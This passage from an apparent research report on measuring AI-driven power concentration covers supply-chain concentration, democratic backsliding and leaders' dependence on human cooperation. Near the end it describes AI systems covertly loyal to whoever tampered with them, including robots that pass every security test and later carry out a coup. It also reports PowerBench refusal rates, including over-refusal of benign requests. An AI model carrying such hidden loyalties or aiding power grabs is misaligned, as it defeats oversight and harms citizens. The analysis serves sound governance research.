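The formula requires no judgement, but it can give very different results for AI hardware. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) calculate an HHI of 0.054, or 540 on the usual scale, which would suggest a competitive market. Yet Stead and Hobbs put NVIDIA's share of AI chip sales in early 2026 at 83%, which implies an HHI of at least 6,889 (83²), and 7,178 if a single rival held the other 17%. They also report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than two-thirds of computing capacity, which gives an HHI of at least 1,480 even if the three have equal shares.

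| What the researcher counts | Where the market is drawn | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly reported ties between companies | 740 companies with ties involving AI chips, computing or hardware | 540 |
| Control of computing capacity | The world's AI computing capacity | At least 1,480 |
| Sales by value | AI chips | At least 6,889 |

Cen and colleagues searched the web for news about 36 AI model developers and used a language model to extract ties between organisations, such as supply deals, investments and partnerships, from more than 13,000 documents. A company's "share" is its share of these ties, so a small pilot project counts as much as a multibillion-dollar chip order. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that revenue shares would probably show more concentration.

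The score is also low because each tie counts towards the customer's share as well as the supplier's. Even if NVIDIA were the supplier in every tie, it would have only half of the total, and with many small customers the HHI would be little more than 2,500. The score of 540 is therefore a poor guide to how much competition there is.

The 83% also depends on which products count as part of the market. If including processors that NVIDIA doesn't make doubled the market's value, NVIDIA's share would fall to 41.5% and its contribution to the HHI to about 1,720. The right boundary depends on which products buyers could use instead. That is a judgement, and an index should include it next to the number.

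Different measures can even show opposite trends in concentration. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, partly because the Gini coefficient has trended upwards. This coefficient measures inequality from 0, when every company has the same share, to 1, when one company has everything. They cite a rise in 1/HHI as further evidence, but by their own definition a higher 1/HHI means less concentration. Both measures can rise at once if hundreds of companies with one or two ties each join the network, because ties become more unequal across companies while the leaders' shares shrink. For someone worried about a few companies dominating everyone else, the leaders' shares matter more.

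### From market share to power

Market share does not measure how much power a supplier has over its customers. A supplier with 80% of a market has little power over customers who could switch next month, while one with 5% could have a lot of power over a ministry whose payroll runs on its software.

Network measures help because they show who depends on whom. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's chips, has no market share if only chip designers' sales are counted. Cen and colleagues use a score called SpringRank, which ranks suppliers above the organisations they supply, and TSMC comes first. The US military and federal agencies rank near the bottom because they mostly buy. But a government can pass laws and seize property, so its place in the supply chain is a poor measure of its power over its suppliers.

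A chokepoint is a supplier that others would struggle to do without. Cen and colleagues look for chokepoints by sorting the network into clusters of organisations that mostly deal with one another, then counting each organisation's partners outside its own cluster. NVIDIA has the most such partners in AI hardware, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. NVIDIA's count gives a rough idea of how many organisations would be affected if it stopped supplying them, but not of how quickly they could replace it. An index needs both, and estimating replacement time usually requires someone who knows the customer's systems.

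Ties can also give power to both sides. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months of the data. Microsoft has put billions of dollars into OpenAI and sells it computing services, but it also relies on OpenAI's models for its own products. Each could harm the other, and counting ties would not show which would back down in a dispute.

Network data also depend on how researchers search for ties. Cen and colleagues searched for 36 developers by name, and the 15 organisations with the most ties in the main ranking are all on that list. They warn that coverage is best around these developers, so the ranking is weak evidence that the 15 are more connected than companies outside the list. The data also rely mainly on English-language pages and leave out private deals, so a company that kept its government contracts secret would look less powerful than one that announced them.

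### Recording events

Researchers can also record particular events, such as a government closing a newspaper or ignoring a court. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) recommends event data for showing in detail how democracy erodes and how people resist, but warns that events are hard to combine into scores that can be compared across countries. For AI, the record could include a company refusing a lawful order, a government dropping a rule after a company threatens to withdraw its services, or a regulator forcing a company to change its plans.

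Event counts rise when more events happen, but also when reporting improves. In a dataset of democratic erosion events that Little and Meng examined, the average number of events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. They took this as a sign of growing media attention, but accepted that it could also reflect more erosion.

Writing the list of events in advance removes part of this problem, because nobody can add events as pessimism grows. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* tracks 37 possible events that would erode American democracy in 2025–2026, of which 11 have occurred. Experts' forecasts of specific events can also be checked against what happens. Bright Line Watch has found its experts too pessimistic in the past and adjusts their forecasts accordingly.

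The supply-chain data show how an AI event record can miss events that get little coverage. In August 2026, xAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove its temporary turbines. The agreement is evidence that a state agency can still constrain an AI company, but it appears in only one of the documents that Cen and colleagues collected that month. The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI appears in 35 documents from April 2026 alone. Reports also conflict. In February 2026, one outlet described a plan for NVIDIA to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and another said that NVIDIA was close to a deal for about $20 billion. An event record therefore needs a rule for settling conflicting reports and people who search for events with little coverage.

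Language models could do much of the reading. Cen and colleagues checked 50 of the ties that their model had extracted and could confirm every detail of 45. Of the other five, one contained an error and most had sources that were no longer available. This check can't reveal ties that the model missed. The model also came from OpenAI, one of the companies in the network. This matters little when a model is extracting names and dates, but it would matter a lot if the model were judging a company's power. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* considers using such models to supplement human democracy coders, and its title suggests that the models have biases of their own.

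### Which components need judges

A countable fact is enough by itself if power could not shift much without the fact changing. If power could shift while the fact stayed the same, the component needs expert judges. For the five components in the three-country example, the rule gives these results:

| Component | A fact worth counting | How power could shift without changing it | Needs judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
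| Elections | How often ruling parties lose and leave office | Leaders gain the means to ignore a defeat that hasn't happened yet | Yes |
| Checks on the executive | How often courts overturn government decisions | Judges avoid the cases that matter most | Yes |
| Access to advanced AI | Who can use the best models, and on what terms | A developer keeps a stronger model secret | Only where disclosure is poor |
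| Need for human cooperation | Numbers of soldiers and officials | Machines become able to do their work while they remain on the payroll | Yes |
| Independent information | Journalists jailed or killed | Owners quietly drop stories | Yes |

Four of the five need judges, so an index of AI-driven power concentration can't avoid the problem that Little and Meng raised, but narrow questions can reduce it. In Marquardt and colleagues' data, pessimism about the world was more than twice as strongly linked to ratings on the vaguest questions as to ratings in general. "If this company cut off the tax office tomorrow, how many months would it take to restore normal service?" is therefore a better question than "How powerful is this cloud company?" It still requires judgement, but experts can give reasons for their answers, and an actual outage would show how accurate they were.

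The index's published data should still include the countable facts even where experts set the score. Suppose experts lower country C's score for checks on the executive from 0.5 to 0.3 in a year when its courts overturned as many government decisions as before. The experts may have noticed that the courts now rule only on trivial matters, or they may just have become more pessimistic. They should have to name the cases that changed their minds.

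## Finding institutions that exist on paper but no longer constrain

In many countries where power has become concentrated, courts still sit, the legislature still votes and elections still take place on schedule. An index that only checked whether these institutions exist would give such countries nearly full marks. A valid index has to distinguish a formal institution, which is a body or rule that exists in law, from a working constraint, which can in practice stop or reverse a decision by those in power.

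Military coups are easy to spot. Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg, writing on the law blog Balkinization (2017), call such rapid collapse "authoritarian reversion" and contrast it with "constitutional retrogression", the gradual decay of elections, free speech and the rule of law. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, lists 24 democracies that have declined substantially in recent decades. Twelve became autocracies by V-Dem's classification, so a measure that registered only collapse would miss the other twelve. Kaufman also notes that illiberal politicians usually start with small challenges inside the constitutional system, and that the long-term effects of these challenges are unclear. The threat is easier to see as they get closer to power, but by then their opponents have fewer ways to stop them.

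### Changes that are each defensible

*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) explains how an elected leader can remove the checks on his power without breaking the law. He copies rules from respected democracies but leaves out whatever kept them fairly harmless there. When critics complain, he names the country he copied.

Her best example combines two countries' election rules. American politicians draw electoral districts to favour their own party, but the districts must have nearly equal populations and each state draws its own. Germany lets district populations vary by up to 15% either side of the average, but it allocates seats so that each party's total matches its national support. A government that combines American gerrymandering with Germany's unequal districts, without either country's safeguards, can steal an election. At the German limits, a vote in the smallest district is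 worth 35% more than a vote in the largest, which has 115 voters for every 85 in the smallest, and the government decides which voters go in each.

Hungary is Scheppele's main case. In 2010, Viktor Orbán's government won 68% of the seats in parliament with 53% of the vote, and the constitution could be amended by a single two-thirds vote. His party, Fidesz, rewrote the constitution in his first term. It added enough judges to the constitutional court to control it, but it also let individuals bring complaints there. That gave the court a good reason to have more judges, so critics could not easily tell whether Orbán was packing the court or helping it. Fidesz also lowered the retirement age for judges, which opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies because the most senior judges held them. Before the 2014 election, it redrew the districts and rewrote the election rules, then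 kept its two-thirds majority with a smaller share of the vote.

A checklist of institutions would have missed most of this, because Hungary had a constitutional court before 2010 and a larger one that heard more kinds of cases afterwards. It makes more sense to ask what the rules do together. For elections, a coder could estimate what share of the vote the opposition would need to win a majority of seats.

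V-Dem's experts did register Hungary's decline. V-Dem's liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines an electoral index with a score for checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. V-Dem's annual *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives Hungary 0.32 for 2025, 0.45 lower than in 2009. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning that it holds multiparty elections but falls short of democracy. These scores stop at the end of 2025, so they don't cover the April 2026 election.

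Poland's experience suggests that a change of government does not quickly restore institutions. A coalition under Donald Tusk replaced the nationalist Law and Justice party after the 2023 election and began to undo that party's changes, but Poland's scores in 2025 were still below their 2015 level.

### Ordinary laws that disable opponents

*Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol 2015) describes how a leader can use the kinds of law that most democracies have against particular opponents, without needing a new constitution. He sues a newspaper for libel until criticism becomes too expensive, rather than closing it. He prosecutes rivals for ordinary crimes. He passes voter registration rules that are supposed to prevent fraud, and he uses surveillance powers meant for terrorists to blackmail or discredit politicians.

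Programmes that promote democracy mostly look for open abuses, and Varol argues that this has given subtler abuses legal and political cover. He wants scholars to study practices instead of sorting countries into types, because the subtler practices also appear in established democracies, including the United States. He concedes that these practices do less harm than open repression and sometimes leave democracy room to recover.

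Some opposition politicians do evade taxes, so a conviction is weak evidence of persecution. Comparing similar cases is more informative. If the tax office audits 40% of the large companies that fund the opposition and 5% of those that fund the ruling party, the difference suggests that it may be targeting the opposition's funders.

The same comparison would work for AI. A government could license powerful models, require security audits and restrict chip exports for good reasons, and then enforce the rules only against developers that refuse to do the government favours. An index that awarded points for having AI regulation would score this as an improvement.

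### The United States in 2025

V-Dem's scores for the United States fell a long way in 2025, but they fell very unevenly.

| V-Dem score for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy index | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Electoral democracy index | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Clean elections, suffrage and elected officials | No change | No change |

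Legislative constraints fell by 29%, which Nord and colleagues round up to a third, to their lowest level in over 100 years. On a scale from 0 to 4, experts' ratings of oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, and their ratings of whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3. Judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

The measures of how elections are conducted, the right to vote and whether officials are elected did not change. The electoral index fell mainly because it includes freedom of expression, which dropped from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025.

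The election scores also look stable partly because V-Dem re-scores most questions about the conduct of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures repeat experts' judgement of the 2024 elections. An index of AI-driven power concentration should mark any score carried over from an earlier year, or readers will mistake the repeated score for evidence that nothing has changed.

There are several reasons to doubt the American ratings. Four of V-Dem's own principal investigators provide a useful check, because they criticise the report in a commentary published with it. They think it overstates the global decline, neglects uncertainty and uses inflated language, and they point out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their liberal democracy score in 2025. But they stand by the data and call the American decline "the big story" of the year.

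Little and Meng's worry that experts have become harsher applies here, since the steepest falls are in expert ratings and 2025 was a year of alarming headlines. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' reassuring surveys don't resolve this worry, because they predate Donald Trump's second term. Some countable facts are consistent with the experts' ratings. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor issues. He dismissed the inspectors general, who investigate government wrongdoing, at 17 or more agencies. His administration also cancelled or redirected spending that Congress had approved.

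The score for Congress is open to dispute even if all these facts are correct. Republicans controlled both chambers and may have let a Republican president act because they agreed with him. That would explain why Congress passed few laws and did not resist him over spending. It explains the low oversight scores less well, because these reflect whether Congress would be likely to question or investigate illegal and unconstitutional conduct, which legislators are supposed to do whatever they think of the president's policies.

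The US score on the liberal democracy index is back at its 1965 level, but this comparison is easy to misread because the main failing in 1965 was that many Black Americans could not vote. Nord and colleagues say the two situations are fundamentally different. A country that denies many citizens the vote can get the same total score as one whose legislature doesn't check the president, which is another reason to publish component scores.

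### Tunisia's return to elections

V-Dem's electoral index for Tunisia rose while President Kais Saïed was consolidating power. Saïed, who had been elected, carried out a self-coup in 2021, seizing powers that the constitution did not give him. Tunisia then held parliamentary and presidential elections between 2022 and 2024. According to Nord and colleagues, both were designed to legitimise Saïed's rule, and most parties boycotted them.

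The return of elections nevertheless raised Tunisia's electoral index by at least 0.1, V-Dem's threshold for counting a country as democratising. Nord and colleagues call this a "technical" U-turn and date its end to 2023. By 2025 the electoral index had fallen to 0.40, and the liberal democracy index was 0.26.

The rise is partly justified, because having an elected parliament is a real difference and even a weak one may become useful later. But the score rose before anyone knew whether the new parliament could constrain the president. Formal items like this can raise an averaged score even when the most important constraints are missing. It would be safer to raise the score only after the parliament has refused the president something he wanted.

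Nord and colleagues say that Benin's improvement since 2021 also looks largely technical. The 2023 election brought the opposition back into parliament, but with only 24% of the seats.

### Measuring constraints in practice

The index should ask about both law and practice. A lawyer could easily answer "Can the AI regulator order a company to withdraw a model?" by reading the statute. To find out whether the regulator has power in practice, the index should also ask, "If the regulator ordered the country's largest AI company to withdraw its best model, would the company do so within a month?" This second question matters more, although experts will disagree more about the answer.

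Next, coders should find, for each institution, the most recent decision that those in power cared about and that the institution could have blocked. They should record whether the institution refused and, if so, whether those in power obeyed. Obedience matters as much as refusal, because a court that regularly rules against the government does not constrain it if the government ignores the rulings.

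| Event | Did the institution refuse? | Did those in power obey? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, and the National Assembly voted to end it | Yes | Yes, within hours |
| The US Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs, and he imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law | Yes | In form, but he pursued the same aim by another route |
| Four US judges ruled against Trump's orders targeting law firms, and the Justice Department appealed | Yes | Unclear until the appeals end |
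| Kuwait's emir suspended the National Assembly indefinitely in 2024 | It no longer could | Does not apply |
| xAI agreed with Mississippi's regulator to remove its turbines | In effect | Unclear until someone checks that the turbines have gone |

The tariff case shows why "obeyed" and "disobeyed" are too few categories. Nord and colleagues say that Trump in effect circumvented the court. A defender could reply that Congress also passed the second law, and that using it complied with the ruling. Coders should record the substitution and let readers judge it. Appeals need their own category, since governments are entitled to appeal.

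Coders should also ignore refusals on trivial matters, and count a refusal as strong evidence only if those in power lost something that mattered to them. Varol explains that authoritarian leaders can use judicial review to improve their democratic credentials, and losing a few unimportant cases would let them do this while giving up little.

A third step is to publish the gap between the legal score and the practical score. Country C in the three-country example scores 0.5 in practice for checks on the executive. If its constitution gives the courts and legislature enough authority to score 0.9 on paper, the gap is 0.4. Reformers can infer from a large gap that new laws probably won't help much.

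The gap can mislead when a government changes the law to match its behaviour. If C's leaders adopted a constitution that removed the powers they had been ignoring, the legal score might fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and the gap would disappear, although nobody had gained any protection. Legalistic autocrats try to do roughly this. The gap can also be negative. Scheppele notes that Britain has traditionally had little formal separation of powers, but V-Dem gives it 0.90 for checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law together. The index should therefore always show both scores next to the gap.

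### Discounting rights by the rule of law

Another approach is to build the gap into the score. The political scientists Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart developed a measure of "effective democracy", which starts from the rights that a country grants and reduces them where officials don't respect the law:

effective democracy = formal rights × rule of law

A country with 0.9 for rights and 0.5 for the rule of law would get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, on the reasoning that a right to a fair trial protects people little if the judge takes bribes. An early version used control of corruption for the second term, and a later one used a broader measure of the rule of law.

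In 2010, Carl Henrik Knutsen, now one of V-Dem's principal investigators, argued that the early version of the index was not a valid measure of democracy because honest administration is different from rule by the people. Officials can be honest or corrupt in both autocracies and democracies. Defenders of the index replied that the rule of law determines how far people can use the rights they have on paper, so they were not adding a second concept.

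V-Dem's 2025 scores can illustrate the problem, with its liberal component as a rough stand-in for the rule of law. (The component also covers civil liberties and checks on the executive.)

| Country | Electoral democracy | Liberal component | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Singapore | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Hungary | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

Bolivia's opposition won the presidency in 2025 and ended nearly 20 years of rule by one party. Singapore has had the same ruling party since before independence. Multiplying by the liberal component puts Singapore slightly ahead of Bolivia and shrinks Bolivia's lead over Hungary from 0.18 to 0.03. It lowers scores most for disorderly democracies, and much less for a government that rewrites the law and then follows it carefully.

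An AI company that wrote most of its own regulations and then obeyed them all would get a high score for compliance. A better way to discount the score for a formal right would be to check whether that right restrains the people it is meant to restrain. If citizens have a legal right to challenge decisions made by government AI systems, coders could look at how many challenges succeeded in cases where the government had something to lose, and whether officials then changed the decision. This takes more work than multiplying by a national score for the rule of law, but it leaves out unrelated things that a national score includes, such as whether land registry officials are honest.

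### When nobody refuses

An institution may have no record of refusing the government because it has lost its power, because it agrees with the government, or because it is so strong that the government no longer proposes anything it would reject.

The number of opportunities matters first. If a healthy legislature rejects a share *r* of the important proposals it considers, and the decisions are independent, the chance that it rejects none of *n* proposals is:

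P(no refusals) = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a healthy legislature refuses 20% of proposals (*r* = 20%), it would approve three in a row about 51% of the time, but ten in a row only about 11% of the time. Three straight approvals are therefore almost no evidence that a legislature has stopped acting as a constraint, though ten are a reason to look closer. Coders therefore need to count how often the legislature could have refused as well as how often it did.

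The formula is too simple when one party controls both the government and the legislature, because *r* may then be close to zero even if the legislature is able to refuse. Congress in 2025 poses this problem. A Congress controlled by the other party would be a better test, since its members would want to refuse and coders could see whether they succeeded.

Where no such test is available, other evidence can help separate agreement from submission. If legislators criticise a bill in public or in private interviews and then vote for it, they are probably submitting. Silence is more likely to mean agreement if the last people who refused kept their jobs, and submission if the government replaced them with loyalists or could replace them with AI. Drafts can reveal the third possibility, that the government weakened its proposals before any vote because it feared the courts.

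Frequent refusals are not always a good sign either. Courts may rule against a government more often because it breaks the law more often. Peru has had seven presidents since 2021, and voters elected only one of them president. A record of checks on the president might make Peru's democracy look healthy, but its liberal democracy score has fallen by 0.20 since 2020, and some scholars blame a legislature with too much power. Coders should therefore record refusals for every powerful body, including those meant to check others.

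If the evidence still can't settle the question, coders should mark the institution as untested and give its score a wide margin of uncertainty. That label probably fits Country B. Its score of 0.9 for checks on the executive may be accurate for the cases its courts have heard, but none of its leaders has yet had a strong reason to defy the courts.

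## Measuring whether leaders still need other people's cooperation

Courts and legislatures have little force of their own. If country B's president ignored a court ruling, the judges would need police officers, soldiers and officials to side with them, or at least to stop working for him. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

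Democracy indices mostly leave out one check on leaders' power, which is their need for other people's cooperation. It used to be safe to assume that this check existed, but AI could remove it without any change in the law. A president could replace most of the police with machines without changing the constitution, the courts or the voting rules, so the country's scores for all three could stay the same. The three-country example therefore scores the need for human cooperation separately.

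### The coalition a leader has to keep

In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020) distinguish between the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition, the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. They argue that leaders with larger coalitions put more emphasis on effective public policy. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on loyalty. If he needs the support of 50 generals, he can give them $2 million each. If he needs five million supporters, he can give them only $20 each, so he would do better to spend the money on roads.

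AI could shrink the winning coalition, in the extreme case to the ruler alone. For example, if drones can do the army's work, the ruler no longer has to keep the generals happy.

One of the theory's proponents explains in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* that it also covers companies, because shareholders vote just as citizens do. A chief executive also needs engineers, who could resign. If AI did their work, they would no longer be part of the coalition he needs, even if every shareholder kept a vote.

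The size of a winning coalition is hard to measure. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in 2008 that selectorate theory's original indicators were too close to a standard measure of democracy. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) builds a replacement from V-Dem data and compares it with eight common measures of regime type. The replacement generally did better at accounting for 30 measures of what governments provide, including within democracies and within other regimes. But V-Dem's indicators mostly describe institutions, so a measure built from them might not change if machines replaced an army.

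*Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) measured coalitions more directly. About 1,000 experts identified the groups behind roughly 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020, using 14 categories that include the military and civil servants. A group counts only if it supports the regime and the regime would be substantially more likely to lose power without that support. The second condition is close to what an AI index needs. Under this definition, soldiers whom a ruler could replace with machines would drop out of the ruler's coalition even while they still had their jobs.

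For democracies, however, the data don't show whose help a leader would need to overthrow the system, because the experts judge whose support keeps it going. All the experts put the military in Myanmar's coalition in 2002, and none put it in Norway's in 2016, but that doesn't mean a Norwegian prime minister could stage a coup without soldiers. An AI index needs a different question: "If the head of government tried to stay in office illegally, which groups could stop him by refusing to work?"

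Existing data could still provide a warning sign. Knutsen and colleagues found that the coalitions behind autocracies grew larger and more diverse during the twentieth century. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, report that an otherwise average regime with one supporting group has about a 10% chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4% for a regime with ten or more. Narrow coalitions are fragile partly because a few insiders can bring the regime down by defecting. If AI let rulers replace those insiders, coalitions could shrink without regimes becoming more likely to fall. Researchers could look for that pattern, but they would need years of data from many countries to be confident of it.

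### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare governments funded by AI profits with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxes. People who pay no tax tend to be less involved in politics, and the government can use this income to keep elites and the military loyal.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and the argument doesn't depend on it. A government can keep its people comfortable and still ignore them, so rising living standards are poor evidence that citizens have kept their influence.

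*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) counts hundreds of studies since 2001 on whether natural resources harm a country's governance. An earlier review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable.

Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disagreed. Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, so they looked at how each country changed as its dependence on resources changed. They found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and either the undermining of democracy or less complete transitions to it. Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since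 about 1980. They attribute the change to what happened in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured oil income that had been going to foreign companies.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that income from outside the tax system helps dictators stay in power, but weaker evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships, which is the greater worry about AI in rich countries. Andersen and Ross's explanation also suggests it matters who collects the money. A government that taxes a leading AI company could come to resemble an oil state, while one whose citizens lose their jobs to a foreign company's AI might just be poorer and more dependent on that company.

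The comparison with oil may also understate the danger from AI. Oil money can pay for soldiers but can't replace them, so even the richest oil monarch needs an army that will obey him.

### Three ways around people who might refuse

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways that AI could make coups easier. The simplest is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. A head of state might push for military systems to put his commands first, regardless of the law. After a coup, he could replace even the people who had helped him.

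One useful indicator is the smallest number of people who have to agree before anyone can change a government AI system's instructions. This is similar to the size of a winning coalition. If a minister can order a technician to rewrite a police system's instructions overnight, the number is one, even though two people are involved. If an inspector who answers to parliament also has to approve the change, the number is two. Nobody publishes these numbers systematically, but coders could work some of them out from contracts, audit reports and interviews, starting with the systems used by the army, the police and the tax office.

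Davidson and colleagues' second risk is hidden loyalty. Military robots could pass every security test and later carry out a coup for whoever had tampered with them. The leader of an AI company could tell his existing AI workforce to build secret loyalties into the next generation of models without anyone else knowing. Because many systems can come from one model, a few compromised systems could corrupt an entire workforce.

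Nobody can count hidden loyalties directly, but coders can record how easy it would be to create one and how likely auditors would be to find it. They could ask whether one person can alter a model's training without review, and how many critical systems come from the same developer. Auditors' skill is testable too, if someone plants loyalties in practice models and counts how many the auditors find. Suppose they find 60% and never raise a false alarm. If a system had a 5% chance of hidden loyalty before the audit, a clean result lowers it to:

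(0.05 × 0.4) ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2%

That is a real improvement, but many governments wouldn't want to take a 2% risk with an army. An index that recorded only "passed an audit" would leave out that risk.

Finally, a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is far better than humans at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking. The gap between a company's internal and public models is a rough measure of this. It is most useful in months:

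exclusive lead = date when outsiders first have an equally capable model − date when insiders first use theirs

If a company starts using a model in January, a rival matches it in April and the company releases it in July, the exclusive lead is three months. Release dates are public, but the dates of first internal use often aren't, and companies have reasons to keep them secret. Coders should also record how many people inside the company can use the model without restrictions, because a three-month lead is less dangerous when thousands of employees share it than when five executives do.

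### Losing influence without a plot

People can lose this kind of influence without anyone planning a coup. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, companies and governments hand work to AI because competitors that do so gain an advantage. Each decision may be sensible, but together they leave the state with little need for its citizens. AI may also draft and interpret laws until ordinary people can't use the legal system without its help.

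*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like this one for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. This is a fair criticism of a forecast, but an index doesn't need that assumption. If progress stalled with half of a government's work automated, the score should stop falling.

The most direct indicator is the share of government decisions that no person is able to refuse. An official is able to refuse a decision only if they understand it, have enough time to consider it, have the authority to stop it, and would not be immediately replaced and overruled for refusing. A human signature on the form does not show that these conditions were met. An official who approves 600 cases in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, and probably cannot refuse them in practice.

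Coders should report the share separately for each kind of decision. If a government automated a million parking fines and left 1,000 arrest warrants to judges, the overall share would be 99.9%. A government that automated the warrants and left the fines to people would score only 0.1%, but it would be much more alarming. The registers of government algorithms that the Netherlands and Britain publish are a place to start, but they describe the systems more than they show whether officials can refuse. To find that out, researchers would have to sample decisions and interview the officials responsible.

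The army's cooperation should be measured separately. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could decline so subtly that no one would notice until it was gone, and notes that researchers still lack a formal framework to define the problem. Coders could start by recording, for each type of operation, how many people would have to comply with an illegal order for it to take effect.

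Economic data are much better. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received around 60% of US GDP for over a century, so a sustained fall would be noticeable. They also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, which is not yet standard practice. But labour's share of income could give a late warning, because workers whose employers could soon replace them have already lost most of their bargaining power, even if their pay is at a record high. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

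Labour's share of tax revenue is a closer measure of how much the government needs its workers. The two shares can differ a lot, as these invented tax rates show:

| Labour's share of income | Tax rate on labour | Tax rate on capital, including AI | Labour's share of tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 10% | 79% |
| 30% | 25% | 10% | 52% |
| 30% | 25% | 25% | 30% |

In the second row, labour's share of income has halved, but the government still gets more than half of its revenue from workers. In the third row, the government has raised taxes on capital, perhaps to support people who lost their jobs, and now gets less than a third of its revenue from workers. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to help citizens. That may be the right policy, but it would also make governments less dependent on those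 citizens. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that redistribution protects people from the market by making them rely on the state.

Most governments publish their revenue by type of tax, so researchers could calculate this indicator for past decades. Treating it as a score by itself would be a mistake because some countries tax companies heavily for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Would AI systems refuse?

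People might worry less about automation if AI systems refused to help with power grabs. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help with shifting power and 192 control requests. The control requests, such as writing violent fiction or explaining how a scam works, shift no power, but a cautious assistant might decline them.

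| Type of request | What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | To reduce someone else's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | Something sensitive that shifts no power | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabbing most often and self-empowerment least often among the three types of power-shifting request. They also refused more often when more people stood to lose. The refusal rate for power grabs was 13.8% when the target was one person and 41.3% when it was a whole society. The odds of refusing a power-shifting request were about twice as high when the user claimed to be an AI agent.

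Martorell and colleagues varied whether the user was a newcomer, established or already dominant, and found no detectable effect on refusals within any single type of request. When they pooled the three power-shifting types, refusals rose somewhat with the user's existing power. An index of concentration mostly tracks people who are already powerful, and the models seem only slightly more likely to refuse them than other users.

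A high refusal rate is not necessarily good, because no request mentions an illegal or harmful method and many describe ordinary ambition. In one power-grabbing request, someone with a new doctorate wants to become the sole licensing officer of a national research archive, a post that would replace a vote by the archive's contributors. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an assistant should help with that.

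The test is also a limited guide to what would happen in a real power grab. The models gave advice and didn't have to carry out orders. They answered each request once, with their reasoning switched off, so a persistent user might have got more help. Another AI model graded the answers, and it agreed with the majority of human graders on 88% of a sample of 60.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused only 2.6% of the power-grabbing requests, while xAI's Grok 4.3 refused 53.1%. Even a model that refused every request would be a weaker check than a person, because its owner could retrain it. A general who wants his soldiers to fire on a crowd has to persuade or frighten them, and some may warn others. But a developer can quietly change every copy of a model at once, and a government that doesn't control the training can switch to another model.

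Copies of a model also tend to refuse the same things. Suppose that a plot needs ten officials, and each has an independent 25% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%

If ten identical copies of a model replaced the officials and all responded the same way, the chance would be 25%. Real officials aren't independent either, since they may share a party or fear the same boss, but they are unlikely to be as similar as copies of one model.

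Results like PowerBench's could therefore supplement the cooperation indicators but shouldn't replace them. Coders should test the version of the model that an institution actually uses. They should count the model's refusals as a constraint on a leader only if that leader can't retrain or replace the model without other people's help.

### When AI strengthens citizens and overseers

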